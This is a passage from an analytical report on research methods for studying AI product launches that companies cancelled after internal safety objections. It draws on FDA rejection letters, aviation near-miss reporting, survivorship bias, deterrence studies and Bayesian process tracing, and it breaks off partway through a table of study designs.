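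A researcher could repeat Lurie's comparison for letters sent before and after September 2025, but the result could mislead because publication may also change the letters. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, expects FDA staff to write them differently now that outsiders will read them. Suppose a typical letter used to contain 12 reasons and the company disclosed two, or 17%. If the FDA started listing only six and the company still disclosed two, the share would double to 33% even though the company was no more open. Counting how many companies disclose a request for a new trial would avoid some of this problem, since the FDA can hardly leave out such a request.

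### What the drug studies can suggest about AI

Drug companies often left serious reasons for a drug's rejection out of their public explanations, even though a government agency had those reasons in writing. AI companies also have investors, rivals and reputations to consider, and usually no outside agency has a second account of their decisions. An AI company's public explanation that a researcher codes as "timing" or "priorities" is therefore not evidence that nobody inside had warned of harm.

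Drug companies disclosed 14% of the reasons and left out six out of seven serious dangers, but these rates may not hold for AI companies, whose incentives are similar but not the same. A drug company wants to sell its product, so it would like to play down an FDA rejection. A company that holds back its own AI system has made a choice, and may look responsible if it cites safety. It could even exaggerate the danger to hide that the system worked badly. An AI company could therefore be tempted either to leave out safety problems, as the drug companies did, or to overstate them.

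The measurement also depends on files that AI companies may not keep and outsiders cannot see. The FDA has a record of every application, so Chahal and colleagues could report that it refused to file 98 of 2,475, or 4%. Nobody has a list of proposed AI releases, so nobody can calculate a similar share for them. FDA reviewers also have to put their reasons in writing, but a company's only record of why it cancelled its voice feature might be "moved to backlog".

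Even the FDA's letters do not always show which problem led to the rejection. If a drug had safety and manufacturing problems and the company announced only the latter, the letter would reveal the omission, but not whether the FDA would have approved the drug if it had been safe.

The closest parallel to an averted AI deployment is a drug that a company's own scientists persuade it to abandon before it applies for approval. The FDA sends a complete response letter only when it declines an application, so it sends none for these drugs. Even if the FDA published all its letters, we couldn't learn from them how often drug companies listen to their own staff.

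## How missing cases distort lessons about safety culture

An organisation's safety culture is the shared habits and beliefs that shape how its people deal with danger, including whether managers listen to their staff. The term spread after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, when nuclear experts wanted a name for failings that went beyond faulty equipment. In a good safety culture, an engineer who notices a danger can report it without fearing for her job, and her manager is willing to miss a deadline because of it. Outsiders often judge an AI company's safety culture by looking at its known failures and asking whether anyone gave a warning. This method misses the warnings that prevented a failure.

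### A hundred dangerous proposals

Suppose several companies propose a total of 100 AI products that would do serious harm if released. Staff object to 80 of them. In response, managers cancel 60 but override the objections to the other 20. Nobody objects to the remaining 20, so the companies release 40 products in all. For simplicity, assume that an incident database records the harm from every one.

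Objections stopped 60 of the 80 products they targeted, or 75%, but those successes aren't in the database. A researcher who reads its 40 entries will find an overridden warning in 20 of them and no warning in the rest. Every warning she finds failed, so she may conclude that objecting is pointless. This is survivorship bias, and reading the entries more carefully would not correct it.

A few leaks and interviews don't correct the distortion much. If 5% of 60 averted cases become known, the researcher sees three successes and 20 failures, and objections appear to work 13% of the time (3 of 23). The public would have to learn about a third of the averted cases before the apparent success rate reached even 50%.

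Real databases also miss most of the harm that occurs, as the estimates for chatbots and self-harm showed. These gaps make the researcher's estimate more accurate. If the database held only half of the 40 incidents, she would find three successes and ten failures, for an apparent success rate of 23%. The size of her error depends on how much more likely an overridden warning is to become public than a successful one. Improving the reporting of incidents but not of averted deployments would therefore make objections look even less effective.

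### The hidden cost of caution

The companies would also propose products that are perfectly safe. Suppose there are 900 of these, and that internal objections stop 90.

| Proposals | Number | Outcome | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, objection heeded | 60 | Stopped | Almost nothing |
| Dangerous, objection overridden | 20 | Released and did harm | An incident with an ignored warning |
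| Dangerous, no objection | 20 | Released and did harm | An incident with no warning |
| Harmless, stopped | 90 | Stopped | Almost nothing |
| Harmless, released | 810 | Released | An ordinary product |

The companies stopped 150 products, 90 of which would have hurt nobody. One of those 90 might have been a good maths tutor or a tool that caught a disease early. The people who would have benefited don't know what they missed, so they can't complain. Stopping all 150 was worthwhile only if preventing the average dangerous release was worth more than 1.5 times as much as the average harmless product. Outsiders can't tell whether it was, because they can't see either group.

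The incident database also makes the objectors seem right more often than they were. All 20 warnings in it were followed by harm, so they all look correct. If staff objected only to the 80 dangerous products and the 90 harmless ones that managers stopped, they were right 47% of the time. Someone who studied only incidents would conclude that worried employees are always right and that managers never listen to them.

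People inside the companies know about all 150 cancelled products but can't be sure which 60 were dangerous. A product lead whose launch was cancelled can insist that her product was one of the harmless ones, and usually nobody can prove her wrong.

### Learning from very few events

Disasters are rare, so an organisation that waits for enough of them to reveal a pattern may wait too long. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways to learn more from limited experience. An organisation can examine more details of the few events it has had and gather more people's interpretations of them. It can also study events that almost happened, or imagine ones that could have.

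March and colleagues recognised that events that almost happened are ambiguous. A pilot's narrowly avoided collision is evidence both that collisions are a real threat and that pilots can avoid them. The invented voice feature, which a staff psychologist persuaded her company to drop, is ambiguous in the same way. Her colleagues could cite it as evidence that the company nearly released something harmful or that its reviews work.

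The management scholar Jerker Denrell studied what happens when the missing cases are failures. Suppose 100 firms bet everything on one product. Half earn a 20% return, and the other half lose 10% and close. Another 100 firms spread their money and all earn 5%. Both strategies return 5% on average, but a business writer who studies only the surviving firms will see returns of 20% and 5% and recommend betting on one product. According to Stanford GSB (2004), Denrell asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had studied failures too. They replied, "we haven't looked at failures, but that's because we're interested in success".

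With averted deployments, the missing cases are the successes rather than the failures, but the practical effect can be similar. The business writer doesn't see how boldness hurt the firms that closed, and the incident researcher doesn't see what caution achieved, so both may end up too favourable to taking risks. The 90 harmless products that nobody released create the opposite bias, because leaving them out hides what was lost through caution.

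### Why managers can draw the wrong lesson too

Managers have more evidence than outsiders, but they may not learn the right lessons from it. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, to explain why firms struggle to improve the way they work. Most of the organisations rewarded people who rescued troubled projects at the last minute more than people who prevented the trouble. The rescuers were promoted and tended to favour others like themselves. A safety reviewer who gets a bad product cancelled in its second week has no such rescue to point to.

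Delay makes the problem worse. A team that skips maintenance or documentation saves time immediately, but the resulting problems appear later. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a manager who needs six more hours of productive work a week from each employee and pressures them to provide it. The employees find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by cutting back on training and improvement. The manager sees only that output has gone up, so he thinks each employee had been slacking for six hours a week rather than two. A company that shortened its safety reviews could make a similar mistake, because its launches would speed up this quarter, while any resulting harm might come a year later, under a different manager.

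The engineers in these organisations also hid serious design problems because they feared how managers would react. At one firm they called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club". If engineers at AI companies do the same, some dangerous products drew no objection because the engineers who were worried kept quiet. An incident with no warning on file could therefore come from a worse safety culture than an incident in which managers overrode a warning. Repenning and Sterman studied factories and product development, so their cases show how this can happen but not how common it is at AI companies.

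People can also mistake good luck for good judgement. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants gave similar ratings after a near miss and a success, but significantly different ratings after a failure. The researchers concluded that people count a near miss as a success, so neither the manager nor the organisation learns from it.

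In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who had information about a near miss were more likely to choose a riskier option. In one, both groups saw the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about a near miss, according to the online supplement to their paper.

Some extra confidence after a lucky escape is reasonable. Suppose an engineer thinks the chance of failure is equally likely to be 10% or 40%, which gives an overall estimate of 25%. After one mission without a failure, she should lower it to 22%. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, but their analysis suggested that participants felt safer and were more willing to take the risk without necessarily thinking that failure had become less likely.

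A dangerous product released over an objection won't always cause a disaster. Suppose 20 such products each had only a 10% chance of doing serious harm. Managers would see about two incidents and 18 uneventful launches, and might reasonably decide that their staff worry too much. Outsiders would hear about the two incidents and decide that managers ignore good advice.

Managers can learn to take near misses more seriously. Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) quotes a paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur than when they saw it as one that almost happened. Leaders can influence which view people take. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study in which NASA recognised more near misses when its leaders emphasised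 safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they emphasised the project's importance. A rise in reported near misses may therefore mean that a company has become better at noticing them rather than more dangerous.

### Studying what goes right

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel thinks investigators spend too much time on failures. If one operation in 10,000 goes wrong, they examine that one and ignore the 9,999 in which people coped with the same pressures and faulty equipment. He calls the usual approach Safety-I and his alternative, which studies how everyday work succeeds, Safety-II.

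Evidence from healthcare gives him some support. *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* notes that a national system in Britain's health service had collected more than four million incident reports since 2003, over three times the number it gives for the much older American aviation system. Yet long-term studies had found little evidence that care was getting safer. This suggests that collecting more reports is not enough, though the reports may have kept care from getting worse.

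Applying Hollnagel's approach to AI would mean watching ordinary release reviews, including the dull ones. An observer would see cases that no incident database would include, such as a team dropping a feature after a reviewer raises a concern.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and one of Hollnagel's critics, argues that his description of Safety-I is a caricature because engineers have never studied only failures. Learning from success is also difficult in practice because bad habits usually turn out well too. An observer who followed the 20 launches that managers approved over objections might see 18 good outcomes and conclude that the managers had excellent judgement. The observer needs more than the outcomes to separate sound decisions from lucky ones.

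### How aviation collects near misses

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) explains that the United pilots told their company, but there was no way to share the information with other airlines.

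The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976 to close this gap. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots, pays for the system, but NASA runs it because NASA has no part in enforcement or investigation, according to the system's newsletter, *CALLBACK*. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others report in their own words what happened and why.

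According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter to clarify something. NASA then sends back the strip of the form with the reporter's name, removes other identifying details and destroys the original. It adds fully analysed reports to a database that anyone can search.

Pilots have a good reason to take part. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

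The system received 106,087 reports in 2023 and had received more than two million by the end of that year. NASA can't order anyone to fix a problem, but it can send an alert to someone who can. After an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for an open one.

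The number of reports is a poor guide to how safe flying is. Hooey quotes Charles Billings, who helped create NASA's incident reporting system, as saying that its value lies in the stories people submit, "not in quantitative knowledge one can gain from counting adverse events". The *New York Times* found that near misses in NASA's database had more than doubled in a decade. According to *Airline Close Calls*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, the newspaper could not tell whether flying had become more dangerous or people had become more willing to report. A similar system for AI could collect useful accounts of how objections succeeded, but it couldn't show what share of objections succeeded.

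### Copying the system for AI

Kris Shrishak, a technology policy researcher, proposed such a system in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023. He argued that catalogues based on news reports do not prevent incidents, and that AI developers should have incentives to share near misses and explain how a serious incident was prevented. Like aviation's system, his would be voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. The Federation of American Scientists has published a similar proposal for a voluntary national reporting hub.

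Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. They found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible, because people won't volunteer information to an agency that might fine them for it. A country that wants both may need a separate system for each. It may also need several systems for different kinds of witness. The FAA alone has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

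Aviation's main incentive for reporting incidents would be hard to reproduce in AI. The FAA can offer pilots immunity because it has the power to punish them, but many AI companies worry more about private lawsuits than about regulators. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) argues that this fear of lawsuits is why companies have not shared their incidents. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. This could make products safer but might also leave outsiders with even less evidence of what insiders had warned about.

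A regulator would also find it harder to notice that an AI company had kept quiet. A reader who commented on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* observed that air traffic controllers can see what aircraft are doing without waiting for a report. An AI oversight body that relied on volunteered evidence could not observe companies this way and would have little leverage. These limits would apply to failures in released products, and even more to products that were never released.

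Who runs the system also matters. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, has proposed an exchange called SAFE, mainly for AI security incidents. In his CircleID article, the pilot and former UN official Gabriel Accascina welcomes the idea but objects that the participating organisations would run the exchange themselves, with governments as "non-controlling observers", so nobody would have NASA's role. He wants reports to stay confidential and the lessons to be public, with narrow exceptions that the company involved could not decide alone. Without such a rule, members could learn from one another's cancelled products while everyone else remained unaware of them.

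### Whether a stopped launch would count

A near-miss system might not cover a launch that staff stopped in review. The International Civil Aviation Organization defines an incident as an occurrence "associated with the operation of an aircraft" that affected or could have affected safety, according to a news story from Georgetown University's McDonough School of Business. By analogy, an AI product cancelled before launch wouldn't count because it never operated.

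NASA's reporting system accepts more than that definition suggests. The FAA invites reports of any "incident or situation" in which someone believes safety was compromised, and a confusing chart can qualify even if no pilot has misread it. According to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, the reports also include descriptions of best practices. An AI reporting system with equally broad rules could accept the cancelled voice feature as a hazardous situation, or the psychologist's review as good practice.

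Wei and Heim draw the line more precisely by describing two stages before a near miss or actual harm. A hazard is a dangerous condition in the system, such as the voice feature's tendency to raise false alarms. A situation arises when the hazard meets the outside world, for example in a public pilot. Neither counts as an incident in their scheme, so the voice feature, which never got past the first stage, would not be one. However, they leave it to whoever designs a reporting system to choose the stage at which reporting begins, and hazards are one of the options. Congress may have to make that choice. According to McGregor, H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June 2026, would define hazards and failure modes as well as incidents and start with voluntary reporting.

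Even if the rules allowed it, the psychologist would have little reason to file a report. Immunity is valuable to a pilot who has strayed into the wrong airspace, but the psychologist has broken no rule, and her confidentiality agreement would still bind her. The company could file the report itself, but would gain little beyond its competitors' goodwill.

Removing identities would also be harder than in aviation. One pilot's report is difficult to trace among 100,000 a year, but only a few companies might be working on a phone assistant that listens for signs of depression. If NASA-style analysts removed the product, the company and the objector's job, they would protect the psychologist but lose much of what could help a researcher understand why her warning succeeded. Hooey stresses that aviation's system is meant to find out why something happened, not who was responsible, and is not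 a channel for whistleblowers. A report on the voice feature might therefore explain the false alarms well but include little about the meeting where managers decided to heed the psychologist's warning.

### Which lessons from incidents hold up

One well-documented failure is enough to show that such a failure can happen and how it unfolded, even if nobody knows how many others people prevented. The TWA crash showed that an ambiguous exchange with air traffic control could lead a crew to fly into a mountain, even if many other crews had understood such exchanges correctly. Amazon's recruiting software showed that a program trained on past job applications can learn to mark down women, whatever finally led the company to drop it.

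*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) uses Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and other disasters to argue that reliable parts are not enough to make an AI system safe, and that designers also have to consider the people and organisations around it. An engineer can apply this lesson without knowing how often nuclear operators' warnings succeed.

An incident can also show that a company ignored a particular warning, which may be all a court needs. Heeding 60 other objections does not excuse managers for overriding one that was right.

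Lists of common causes are less reliable when averted cases are missing. Suppose investigators find that teams were under deadline pressure in 90% of AI incidents. If 90% of the teams whose products reviewers stopped were under the same pressure, that pressure doesn't explain why some products got through. The investigators would need the averted cases to make this comparison.

Incident databases also give a misleading picture of where the dangers are, because they omit the problems that reviewers always catch. Suppose that in one year reviewers stop all 30 products that would have leaked private data, but only half of the 30 that would have given dangerous medical advice. The database will contain 15 medical incidents and no leaks. A company that responded by moving its privacy reviewers to medical products could soon have privacy leaks as well as medical incidents.

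Incident records are least useful for the questions people most want to answer about safety culture, which are how often warnings work and which companies listen. Ranking companies by these records can even produce the wrong order.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous proposals | 100 | 100 |
| Staff objections | 80 | 10 |
| Objections that managers heeded | 60 | 0 |
| Incidents | 40 | 100 |
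| Incidents with an ignored warning | 20 (50%) | 10 (10%) |

Suppose managers at Company A heed three-quarters of objections, while managers at Company B heed none and most of their staff have stopped raising them. A reporter looking for ignored warnings would find twice as many at Company A, and in a much larger share of its incidents. Company A would appear to have the worse safety culture because its employees still speak up.

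The total number of incidents ranks the two companies correctly here only because both started with 100 dangerous proposals. If Company B were a fifth of the size and otherwise the same, it would have 20 incidents and two ignored warnings, compared with Company A's 40 incidents and 20 ignored warnings. Company B would look better on both measures, even though its managers ignored every warning.

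## Research methods for decisions that produced no product

Political scientists have faced a similar problem since the early 1960s in studying why some towns never debated an obvious grievance and how often threats prevent wars. In both cases, much of the evidence concerned things that had not happened. Their methods, and some of their mistakes, are useful to anyone who studies cancelled AI products.

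### Grievances that never reach a decision

Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, argued that researchers who study only decisions overlook much of how power works. A community's values, rules and power relations can stop a grievance from becoming an issue that somebody has to decide. They called this nondecision-making and distinguished it from deciding not to act, which involves considering the matter.

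In a study of a small town called Springdale, school administrators had serious grievances but kept quiet because they knew the town's rural values and its tradition of settling everything by unanimous vote. An engineer who never gives a warning because she expects her manager to ignore it is in the same position. So is a product team that drops an idea because it expects the safety reviewers to refuse it. Neither case is an averted deployment, because nobody objected, but the second may prevent as much harm as an objection would.

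Bachrach and Baratz also discuss what an earlier writer called the "rule of anticipated reactions". If a president sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass, his perfect record doesn't show that he has power over Congress. Similarly, a review board with a 100% approval rate may have little power, or teams may fear it so much that they bring it only safe products.

Bachrach and Baratz argued that although nobody can observe something that didn't happen, a researcher can still observe the grievance and the obstacles that kept it quiet. In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam (1975) argued that the concept of nondecisions had never become a useful tool, and that an ordinary study of decisions could serve the same purpose. He also complained that the concept mixed up covert control with a more general bias in how a community operates. That distinction is useful for studying AI companies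 because, even if both produce the same silence, a manager who privately tells staff to stop raising concerns is different from a launch schedule that leaves no time for them.

In *The un-politics of air pollution*, Crenson (1971) compared cities to explain why many American cities with dirty air had failed to make a political issue of it. East Chicago, Indiana, and neighbouring Gary were both heavily polluted steel towns, but East Chicago acted in 1949 and Gary waited until 1962. Crenson thought that U.S. Steel, which dominated Gary, had delayed action there largely through its reputation, without having to campaign against it.

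The comparison with East Chicago makes it plausible that Gary could have acted sooner. A researcher could likewise compare two companies that developed similar companion chatbots, one of which cancelled its product after staff objected, and ask why nobody objected at the other. The companies would also differ in size, finances and much else, so a single pair could suggest an explanation but not confirm it.

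### Threats that leave no crisis to study

In the 1980s, several scholars used case studies of international crises to argue that deterrence often fails. Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, replied that these scholars' procedures were "so biased as to be useless". When a threat deters an enemy completely, there is no crisis, so a study of crises leaves out deterrence's greatest successes. Incident databases similarly leave out successful objections to AI deployments, because a system that is never deployed causes no incidents.

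Choosing cases by their outcome can also make a real cause look unimportant. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, illustrate this with hypothetical data on regional governments. Across all the governments, each extra point of civic engagement goes with 0.77 extra points of performance. Among those that score at least 120 for performance, the figure falls to 0.18. A government with little civic engagement can reach 120 only if something else helps it, so engagement seems to make little difference in this group.

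A study of AI disasters would include companies with good safety reviews only when something unusual had gone wrong, so the reviews would look less useful than they were. Collier and Mahoney explain that selecting cases by the suspected cause doesn't create this distortion, at least when the relationship is linear. A better study would therefore choose some companies with strong review boards and some without, then find out what each released and stopped.

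Even that design has a weakness, because the people under study help determine which cases exist. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, points out that only a very determined state will challenge an opponent it expects to fight. Credible threats deter less determined challengers before a crisis begins. During the crisis, an opponent's credible threats are then more likely to fail than its less credible ones, because only determined challengers are left.

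A strict review board could have a lower refusal rate than a lenient one and still keep more risky products off the market. Suppose two companies each have 50 ideas for risky products. The first company's board is strict, so teams drop 40 of the ideas before review. The other ten have the chief executive's support, and the board stops only three. The second company's board is lenient, so teams submit all 50 ideas and the board stops 20. The strict board refused 30% of the ideas it reviewed and the lenient one 40%, but the first company kept 43 risky products off the market and the second only 20.

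### A test for including a case

Researchers need some negative cases, in which the outcome they are studying did not happen. There are usually far too many to study them all. A researcher asking why wars start could list every pair of countries at peace, but would learn little from a pair such as Switzerland and Paraguay. Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, advise including a negative case only if the outcome was possible.

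An averted deployment, by definition, had a realistic prospect of release. The released products that researchers compare it with should likewise be ones that somebody might have stopped. Releasing a routine spell-checker update that worried nobody, for example, is not evidence that a company ignores warnings.

Including irrelevant cases also makes an effect look smaller. Achen and Snidal give the example of a study that finds that an alliance with the same superpower makes war between two countries 10% less likely. If half the pairs never had hostile intentions, the whole effect comes from the other half, where it must be 20%. A study that mixed spell-checkers with medical chatbots would underestimate the effect of safety reviews in the same way.

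The research group AI Impacts uses stricter criteria. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it, because of concerns about downsides that would not directly affect them. A company that cancelled a chatbot purely because it feared lawsuits would not qualify. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases it has investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. A longer list of cases the group has yet to investigate includes airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

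AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. But its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* acknowledges that it is often unclear who could have captured the value, and calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. For example, releasing COVID-19 vaccines two months earlier could have saved many lives, but might not have earned Pfizer and Moderna any more money. If a company had nothing to gain from a release, its decision to hold back is weak evidence of restraint.

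These rules and the definition of an averted deployment can be combined into five questions.

| Question | Evidence for a yes |
|---|---|
| Could the organisation have released the system? | A working version, a budget and a launch date |
| Did the people who decided expect to gain from a release? | A revenue forecast, or a rival's success with a similar product |
| Did someone inside warn of harm before the decision? | A dated message or minutes |
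| Would the harm have fallen mainly on people outside the organisation? | The wording of the warning |
| Would the release have gone ahead as planned without internal objections? | Drafts of the decision, or similar products that drew no objection and came out |

To count as an averted deployment, a case needs a yes to the first, third and fifth questions. The second and fourth show how much restraint the decision took, so a researcher should record the answers but not exclude a case because of them. For OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, all five answers are yes, though the last depends on the company's own account. Google's refusal to help a financial firm decide who should get loans probably fails the first question, because nobody reported that a system was close to ready.

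"Could have released" is a matter of degree, and any cut-off is open to dispute. *Appendix F*, which explains how a study of economic nationalism and geopolitical competition chose four negative cases, describes trying to apply Mahoney and Goertz's rule. The researcher set the threshold for each factor at its median and then at its average, but could dismiss very few cases either way. The appendix argues that such thresholds are subjective and may exclude informative cases, whereas including irrelevant cases only makes a real relationship look weaker. That defence is reasonable when the aim is to test whether a relationship exists, but it doesn't work for counting averted deployments, because every idea that nobody seriously meant to build would inflate the total.

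The choice of cases can decide the result. Fearon describes a dispute between two pairs of scholars over threats made to protect a third country. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett found 58 cases and judged that the threats had worked in 34 (59%). Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein thought that only ten of those cases qualified and that the threats had worked in at most two. Both pairs used the same definition but disagreed about how to prove that a state had intended to attack or defend. Huth and Russett relied on public statements and troop movements, while Lebow and Stein wanted documents and historical context. Achen and Snidal mention that one study treated the 1958 crisis over the island of Quemoy as a success for deterrence, another treated it as a failure, and a third left it out as not acute enough.

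Researchers who study averted deployments would face the same argument about how to prove that a company intended to launch. They should publish the cases they reject, with reasons, and report their results under both a strict and a loose rule for including cases.

### Weighing the evidence in a single case

The fifth question in the test is the hardest. Researchers can approach it through process tracing, which uses detailed evidence to work out whether one thing caused another in a particular case. Mahoney (2012) phrases the question as "Was X a cause of Y in case Z?" Here X is the internal objections, Y the cancellation and Z the product.

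Some evidence can settle whether an objection stopped a deployment. If the psychologist who objected to the hypothetical voice feature sent her message the day after the company cancelled it, her message did not cause the cancellation. If the minutes record that the company will launch unless she objects, and she then objects, there is little doubt that her objection stopped the launch. Most evidence is less conclusive, and its weight depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than under another.

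Suppose a researcher initially sees a 30% chance, or odds of 30 to 70, that internal objections caused the decision to stop a deployment. She then finds a risk memo dated two days before the decision. She judges that such a memo is six times as likely to exist if objections caused the decision as if they didn't. She multiplies the first number by six to get odds of 180 to 70, or a 72% chance.

Next she reads the company's statement that its priorities had changed. A company might well say this whatever the reason, so suppose the chance of such a statement is 80% if objections decided the matter and 90% if something else did. The odds become 144 to 63 and her estimate falls only from 72% to 70%, so the statement is very weak evidence even if it is true.

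If the researcher found a second memo and multiplied the odds by six again, her estimate would rise to 94%. That would be justified only if the second memo was independent of the first. If its writer had copied the first memo, her estimate should not change. With a prior of 10% instead of 30%, the first memo would raise her estimate to only 40%. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often objections decide such cases, so a careful researcher would show the result for several priors.

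Failing to find a memo is also evidence, but its strength depends on how well the company keeps its records. Suppose a researcher starts with a 30% estimate that objections decided the matter. At a careless company, a memo might survive and reach her 30% of the time if they did, and 5% of the time if they didn't. Finding nothing would then lower her estimate only to 24%. At a company that keeps nearly everything, those chances might be 90% and 15%, and finding nothing would lower her estimate to about 5%. Legal duties to keep records would therefore make it easier both to confirm cases and to rule them out.

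The competing explanations must not overlap. "Objections decided it" and "money decided it" can both be true, as they may have been for OpenAI's adult mode, so it is better to separate four possibilities:

- Objections alone would have been enough, and money alone would not.
- Money alone would have been enough, and objections alone would not.
- Either would have been enough.
- Only the two together were enough.

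Objections were a deciding reason in the first and last of these scenarios. A memo about harm is likely in three of them, including one in which the product would have been stopped for financial reasons anyway, so such a memo may be weaker evidence than it looks.

Researchers also have to specify whether they mean one person's objection or all the internal objections together. If the psychologist had stayed silent, a colleague might have raised the same concern a week later, and that objection would have stopped the deployment without her message. It therefore makes more sense to consider all the internal objections together when deciding whether a case counts as an averted deployment.

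Courts regularly infer intentions from behaviour. Bachrach and Baratz made this point in reply to a complaint similar to one some people will have here, that these methods amount to mind-reading. A company's behaviour after a cancellation can be especially informative. If the company revived the voice feature as soon as money became available, without addressing the false alarms, a lack of money was probably the deciding reason for the cancellation.

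### Whether the product would have done harm

A company can cancel a product because of an objection and still be wrong about the danger, so whether the product would have been released and whether it would have hurt anyone are separate questions. Suppose there is a 72% chance that the voice feature would have been released if nobody had objected, and a 25% chance that it would have seriously harmed someone if released. The objections then probably stopped the release, but the chance that they prevented serious harm is only 18% (0.72 × 0.25).

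Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, offer a way to break the second question into parts. They calculate the expected loss from each decision a system makes as

P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the chance that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, A, and E[S | H] is the average severity of the harm.

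A company often knows a product's error rate before cancelling it. The voice feature wrongly flagged one healthy teenager in eight, so if 80,000 healthy teenagers had used it, about 10,000 would have received false alarms. It is much harder to know how many of those false alarms would have led to real harm. If 1% had, 100 teenagers would have suffered. If a nurse had checked each result before the user saw it, the number might have been ten. The calculation also leaves out harm from systems that work as intended. A companion chatbot, for example, could harm lonely people by making them dependent on it.

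Srivastava and Sah apply their formula to the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a software error. They estimate that the expected loss would have been about $74 million if people had had to approve unusual orders and the firm had had a way to halt trading quickly, assuming a 15% chance that a failure would still have caused harm. They also work backwards from the loss to a 98% chance that the software would fail, but nobody can infer from a single disaster that it was almost certain to happen. The results depend heavily on assumptions even for this well-documented accident, and researchers studying a cancelled product have no accident to start from.

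Researchers can sometimes get better evidence when a rival releases a similar product, or when the company later releases the same one, by seeing what happens to its users. The comparison works only if the products and their safeguards are similar enough. Sometimes caution prevents people from collecting the evidence. AI Impacts notes that opponents of geoengineering experiments argue that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, and that their opposition is why nobody has done the research.

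### Estimating how many cases are missing

Researchers can estimate the total number of averted deployments by taking two lists of them and counting the cases that appear on both. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one list has 20 cases, another has 15, and five cases are on both. The first list then includes a third of the cases on the second. If it also includes a third of all cases, there are 60 cases in total. The two lists together contain 30 different cases, so another 30 would be missing from both.

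This method works only if being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. Two people who read the same newspapers and follow the same leaks will find many of the same cases. If there were 60 cases but the lists shared ten instead of five, the estimate would be 30 (20 × 15 ÷ 10), half the true number.

Cases that never leak cause a worse error. Suppose 60 averted deployments might leak and 200 never will, because everyone involved was satisfied with the outcome. Two lists based on leaks could overlap exactly as the method requires and still give a total of 60, which counts only the cases that might leak. Searching more newspapers would not reveal the other 200.

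The estimate can also be too high if the researcher misses matches. One list may describe "a voice product at a large technology company" while the other uses its code name, which hides that they are the same case. If she missed two of the five matches, her estimate would rise from 60 to 100. With so few matches, chance alone could also change the estimate a lot. She should look for lists that depend on different sources, such as one based on court exhibits and another on interviews with former staff, and treat the result as a rough guide.

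When the missing cases are too different from the known ones for such an estimate, a researcher can still calculate the range of answers the data allow. Srivastava and Sah cite Charles Manski, an economist who developed ways to set bounds when some data are missing. Suppose a group of companies discloses that it stopped 100 releases, and a researcher can establish the deciding reason for 40 of them. Internal objections decided 10 of those 40. The true share is 10% if objections decided none of the other 60, and 70% if they decided all of them. Without further assumptions, the researcher can conclude only that the share lies within that range.

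That is a wide range, but it would rule out both the claim that objections never work and the claim that they explain nearly every cancellation. She could narrow it by assuming that objections were at least as common among the 60 unexplained cases as among the 40 explained ones, which would raise the lower limit to 25%. The assumption has some support because satisfied employees rarely leak, but many of the unexplained cases could be dull failures that nobody bothered to write down. If she states the assumption, readers can reject it and return to the wider range.

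The bounds depend on knowing that there were 100 stopped releases. For most companies nobody outside has that number.

### Studies that begin before the decision

Researchers could avoid many of these problems by starting before anyone knows which products will come out. Four designs are worth considering.

| Design | Bias it reduces | Access it needs | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
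| Register of planned launches | Studying only products that came out or caused a scandal | Launch plans, from a fixed early stage | Use vague entries, or settle doubtful cases before registering them |
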